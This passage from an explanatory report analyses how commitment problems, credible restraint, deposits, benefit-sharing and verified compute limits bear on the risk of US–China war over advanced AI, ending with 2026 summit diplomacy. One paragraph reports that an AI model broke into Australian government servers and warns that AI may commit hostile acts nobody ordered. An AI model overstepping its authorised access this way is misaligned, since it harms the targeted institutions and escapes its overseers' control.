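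A limit on where a weapon can go is simpler to build and check. Patell and Guest, for example, imagine a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate against the rival either, so the United States would give up some of its ability to deter an attack.

### Putting something valuable at risk

The United States could also hand over a deposit that it would lose if it broke its promise. Money returned on a fixed date would only encourage it to wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which the United States could place in a country it does not control and use remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

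The earlier disarming-strike example shows roughly how large a deposit would have to be. The declining state could secure 35 out of 100 by fighting today, while AGI that allowed the strike would let the leader take 90 later. If such AGI were certain, the leader would have to risk a deposit of 25, a quarter of everything in dispute. This would reduce its gain from attacking to 65, which leaves 35 for the declining state and makes peace possible. If the declining state saw only an 80 per cent chance that AGI would allow the strike, a deposit of 10 would be enough.

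The deposited chips might lose much of their value as AI made new ones cheaper. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grew, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

An automatic penalty would not need a host. For example, a switch could cut the power to military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the nuclear agreement with Iran. Under a 2015 United Nations resolution, a complaint that Iran had broken its commitments would bring sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A power switch would be much riskier, because a false alarm could leave the country defenceless and a rival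 might try to cause one.

These measures fit the theory best because they reduce the gain from breaking a promise. They are also the ones the United States is least likely to accept. Patell and Guest say the measures fall far outside normal security policy, and that it is not obvious the country should adopt them.

### When weaker measures are enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make believable to a rival who is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to trample them. Even then, major policy changes combined with technical breakthroughs might work. They think a rival is more likely to doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample them.

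The rival multiplies these three chances to estimate its risk of being trampled. If it puts them at 60, 70 and 90 per cent, the risk is 38 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent at which it should attack. If American measures reduced only the last chance, from 90 to 60 per cent, the risk would fall to 25 per cent and the rival should wait. But if the rival were certain of the first two, the same measures would leave the risk at 60 per cent and would not prevent the attack.

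This is a good reason to pass laws and make public promises, even though they could never completely reassure a frightened rival. The argument depends on the rival believing that some American governments would choose not to use their full power. In Fearon's and Powell's models, every rising state takes what it can get, so evidence of good intentions would change nothing.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

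A leader could also make peace more valuable to its rival. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases. This is a modern form of the compensation that Fearon compared to his own solution, except that it would come from the leader rather than from a weak neighbour.

In the main example of Fearon's model, the best peaceful offer fell 1.4 short of what the declining state could expect from fighting immediately. If the rising state could add a gift worth 1.4 from outside the dispute, peace would be as good as war for the declining state. The rising state would still keep 4, twice what it could expect from fighting.

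The gift works only if the rising state cannot take it back later. Access to an American AI service would not work, since the provider could cut it off at any time. The design of a new medicine would, because China could keep making the medicine even if relations with the United States broke down. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology may increase American influence, but it does not reassure China, because it leaves those companies dependent on a rival.

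Medicines and economic growth would not protect China from a disarming strike, however. Sharing advanced AI itself would do more, since it would reduce the shift in power as well as compensate China for it. But it would also require a much larger sacrifice from the United States, which would permanently give up part of its lead, and China could use the technology for its armed forces. More organisations would hold dangerous AI, which would create more opportunities for theft and misuse. A government might reasonably accept these drawbacks if it thought war was likely, but Burdette and Demelash estimate that the danger is low, which makes them harder to justify.

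### Surviving a rival's lead

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy starts from a different problem, which is how the United States can stay safe whoever reaches AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack, meaning absorb it and still retaliate, has less reason to fire first in a crisis.

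Frelinger and Mueller want an American AI industry that can withstand disruption, and armed forces that can counter new AI weapons as a rival develops them. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the race and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow anyone down.

The strategy would make the United States less likely to start a preventive war, because a rival's AGI would threaten it less. If American leaders expected war to destroy 20 per cent of what was at stake, then by Powell's condition they could be certain to fight over a shift of 0.4 in China's chance of winning, but not if American countermeasures reduced the shift to 0.2. Unlike a promise, countermeasures do not depend on China's intentions.

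But they would do little to reassure China, because an America that could survive any attack might be more willing to use its own AI aggressively. Chinese leaders would feel safer only if their country could survive an attack too, as both sides could in the Cold War, and the United States would have to accept that.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack on AI development. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by strengthening or hiding data centres. Punishment threatens retaliation. Reassurance makes peace more attractive through openness or agreements to share technology.

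The earlier example of a cyberattack shows how the three compare. The attack cost the rival 1 and had a 5 per cent chance of stopping an American AI project that would cost it 100. Each approach could prevent the attack by itself, but only with a large change:

| Approach | What it would have to achieve by itself |
|---|---|
| Denial | Cut the attack's chance of success from 5 per cent to below 1 per cent |
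| Punishment | Threaten a loss of more than 16, if the United States has a one-in-four chance of identifying the attacker |
| Reassurance | Cut the loss that the rival fears from 100 to below 20 |

Much smaller changes would be enough if they were combined. If the United States halved both the chance of success and the feared loss, the attack would be worth only 1.25. A threatened loss of 2, with the same one-in-four chance of identifying the attacker, would then deter it.

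Some of these measures work against each other. Hiding a data centre protects it but makes openness harder, and a threat of severe retaliation may undo the effect of friendly assurances. Good defences and a less frightened rival help even when nobody can tell who attacked, unlike punishment.

### Whether a clear lead makes democracies safer

Dario Amodei thinks the greater danger is that China will lead. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he did not want the United States to lose its lead. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects.

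Amodei gives two reasons. Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party might take risks with AI that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects' AI worked safely, they could use it to dominate democracies by force, for example with drones. He said he agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose view Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei supported coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

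This plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a lead of a few months would not leave time for an extra year or two of safety work. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. In its better scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not make it wrong.

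Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never explains how a better AI model would lead to military domination, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained people. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

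How a lead in AI affects the risk of war depends on how much military power it brings. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a year or two would not let the United States or China dominate the other. The same lead would frighten China more if AI spread much faster.

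A modest lead is therefore easier to justify than an overwhelming one. If both sides expected war to destroy 30 per cent of what was at stake, peace would remain possible under Powell's condition as long as the lead raised America's chance of winning by less than about 0.43. Amodei's argument is strongest where the lead gives companies time for safety work, because using that time would also let China catch up. It is weaker as a case for lasting superiority, because Chinese leaders have no reason to assume that America would show restraint.

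The AI Futures Project would give up more of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious about negotiating. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

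An American pause would be more believable than a statement of good intentions, because the American lead would shrink for as long as China kept working. But the United States would still have its chips and researchers, and could start again whenever it chose.

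## Verified limits and talks between Washington and Beijing (2026)

If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI research, neither would fall behind if both complied, but either could gain by cheating in secret. Such an agreement can solve the commitment problem only if each country would notice the other's cheating and respond early enough to cancel out the advantage.

Suppose a state that broke the rules would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead in AI. Its rival would take 4 months to notice and another 6 to respond, for example by restarting its own project. The response would come after 10 months, in time to stop the lead from becoming decisive, so the state would have little reason to cheat. But if AI progress sped up and the state needed only 6 months, the response would come 4 months too late. Even if the rival noticed at once, its response would take the full 6 months.

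The rival could protect itself by keeping chips and researchers ready, so it could respond within a month. But the same preparations would help a cheater move faster, so a pause that both sides can end quickly needs closer inspection than one that would take years to reverse.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are wasteful for the same reason as wars, yet states have seldom agreed to limit their arms, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn things that would help an attacker.

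Their model can be applied to the example used for Powell's condition, in which the good is worth 10, war costs each side 1, and a new weapon would raise the rising state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the weapons programme costs 0.2 per period and has a 50 per cent chance of success in each. Without an agreement, the declining state would attack at once, which would leave the declining state with 6 and the rising state with 2. An agreement would save the 2 that war destroys. If the rising state received all of that saving, keeping the agreement would be worth 4 to it.

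If nobody could detect the programme, cheating for one period would be worth 4.25. If detection meant war, cheating would be worth less than 4 once the chance of detection exceeded 28 per cent. The faster the weapon, the better the inspections must be:

| Chance that the programme succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 80% |
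| 80% | no inspection is good enough |

Coe and Vaynman rule out cases like the one in the last row by assuming that a rival can react before a cheater has much chance of finishing. They then show that some level of inspection always supports an agreement, as long as the inspectors learn nothing else of military value. The assumption about reaction time is reasonable for battleships but may not hold for AI that speeds up its own development.

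Inspectors usually do learn other things. In the example, the rising state could expel them and build the weapon openly, so it will not accept an agreement worth less than about 3.3. That leaves at most 6.7 for the declining state, which would do better to attack if inspections raised its chance of winning a war from 0.7 to more than about 0.77. Inspections therefore create their own commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot promise not to use what it learns.

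### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz to explain why. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it would learn how to reach him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

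Koblentz found no evidence for the common view that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Debs and Monteiro's claim that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no programme, since American investigators proved this after the invasion. But those investigators had the support of an occupying army. The United States also invaded even though United Nations inspectors had entered a presidential palace in December 2002. The fear of exposure therefore explains Iraq's years of obstruction better than it explains the decision to go to war.

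Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers and conscription gave countries a large reserve of trained men. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany. But Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and shown France how weak the British forces protecting it were.

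During the Cold War, better satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach an agreement in 1972. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

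These cases support Coe and Vaynman's argument, although much of the evidence comes from officials' statements about the risks of inspection, which they may have exaggerated. Soviet political leaders, for example, eventually concluded that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A technical solution is also useless if neither government wants a deal, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. But hostility does not necessarily rule out a deal, since War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that states have agreed to limit arms in tense periods as well as calm ones.

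### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked in *Dual Use Deception* how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones. Control is hardest when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, nearly all of which contain other secrets.

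In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this zone. Software that manages a company's deliveries can also plan an army's supplies, and a drone that surveys crops needs few changes to look for soldiers. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector trying to learn what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

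One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Military systems could carry a hidden digital mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can check. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. Both countries later moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them and kept space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

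A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies would set these standards, audit its members and deny advanced military AI to outsiders that refused to comply. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons, because governments are large customers and could choose to buy only from members. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the treaty banning chemical weapons, since exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

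The cartel would do little to prevent the kind of power shift that might cause a war. Vaynman and Volpe say it would work only if a secret lead were short and brought a limited advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. A government that feared a rival's decisive strategic advantage would not believe those conditions held. A state could also cheat by leaving the mark off its military systems or using an unmarked civilian model to design weapons. The proposal is more useful for ordinary arms control, such as helping a state tell an armed drone from a commercial one.

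### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI could instead restrict the computing power that developers use. Advanced AI chips are the easiest part to track, because only a few companies can make them. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show whether one is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards, and each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would later report how it had trained its models, and inspectors would test whether the saved records matched. A developer that hid a large run would have to account for what its chips were doing during that run.

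Much of the technology for such checks is unfinished. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could back each other up. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They found that many of the tools needed did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could estimate where a customer's chips were. That could help catch smugglers, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

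Limits on computing would also miss some important changes. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists the amount of computing needed to reach critical levels of ability as one of the main unanswered questions. A government therefore could not be sure that a given limit was low enough, and better algorithms could later make it too high. Since 2024, developers have been able to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing while it is in use. A rule that covered only training would not prevent this, or stop a state from copying a finished model, which needs very little computing.

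Inspectors could count nearly all of a country's AI chips and still miss enough to fill a large data centre. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. If inspectors found 98 per cent of five million, they would miss 100,000, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre held when it opened in 2024. The missing chips might be scattered or broken, but a worried rival could not assume so.

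The risks of inspection are serious for AI too. A list of data centres and their power supplies would help inspectors, but a rival could also use it to choose targets for sabotage. Someone with access to the machines might steal a model or learn about military projects. The missile treaty of 1987 suggests that devices that report only whether a site is keeping to the rules could partly solve this problem. Both governments would have to trust that the devices reported accurately and revealed nothing else. If the United States and China developed and tested the devices together before they had an agreement, they could start checking sooner.

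### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to start talks between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. They also endorsed "strategic stability", but according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, their governments meant different things by it. The White House emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a general doctrine for the relationship.

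The plan became more definite when Xi visited Washington in September. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

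The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement still called the technology AI. The next exchange would take place by November according to the Americans and in November according to the Chinese. Neither side's announcement of the dialogue and channel limited AI development or provided for inspections.

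Such a channel could help after an accident or a false alarm. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Australian government servers, and *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, warned that AI could now commit hostile acts that no government had ordered. If a Chinese or American model broke into the other country's servers, officials would need a quick way to explain that it was not an attack. The other side might not believe them, but an explanation within an hour would be better than none.

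A false intelligence report had already brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An American military analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship, which was in the Middle East, and wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board it, but officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

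The title of The Intercept's account, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), overstates the evidence, since boarding one ship need not have led to war. The planned operation had a preventive aim, although the United States was not responding to growth in China's own power. It was meant to stop the supply of weapons parts, and false evidence had created the motive. American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo through a direct channel, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer.

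### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more specific understanding, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," he told CNBC, as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement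 released after the talks included the agreement. By late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Human involvement could mean that an officer decides on each attack, or only that someone approves a plan and lets AI carry it out. Outsiders would struggle to verify either, because a software update could later remove the approval step. If both countries kept the promise, it could reduce the danger of the "flash war" that Brundage fears. But it would not limit how powerful either country's AI became, so a country could still gain a decisive advantage even if its officers approved every strike.

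### The Manchester Compact and the dispute over chips

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

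The compact is still a proposal. Its independent checks could give governments useful experience with inspection, and disclosure might make a rival's progress less surprising. But to reassure a government that feared falling behind, the checks and disclosures would have to cover the most advanced unreleased models, which companies and armed forces have the most reason to keep secret. Trump's opposition to global rules is another obstacle.

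| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Effect on a power shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Whatever risks the two governments raise | None unless it leads to limits |
| Incident channel | Accidents and false alarms | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Automated escalation | None |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control and hidden risks | Small, unless disclosure covers the most advanced models |
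| American chip controls | China's military use of AI | Slow China's progress without its consent |

Only the chip controls directly affect which country leads, and the Shenzhen meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). New American restrictions on chips were already straining the improved relationship (CNA, 2026, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The United States could offer to relax the controls if China let inspectors check how it used the chips. China would gain computing power, but it would probably ask for inspections of American data centres too.
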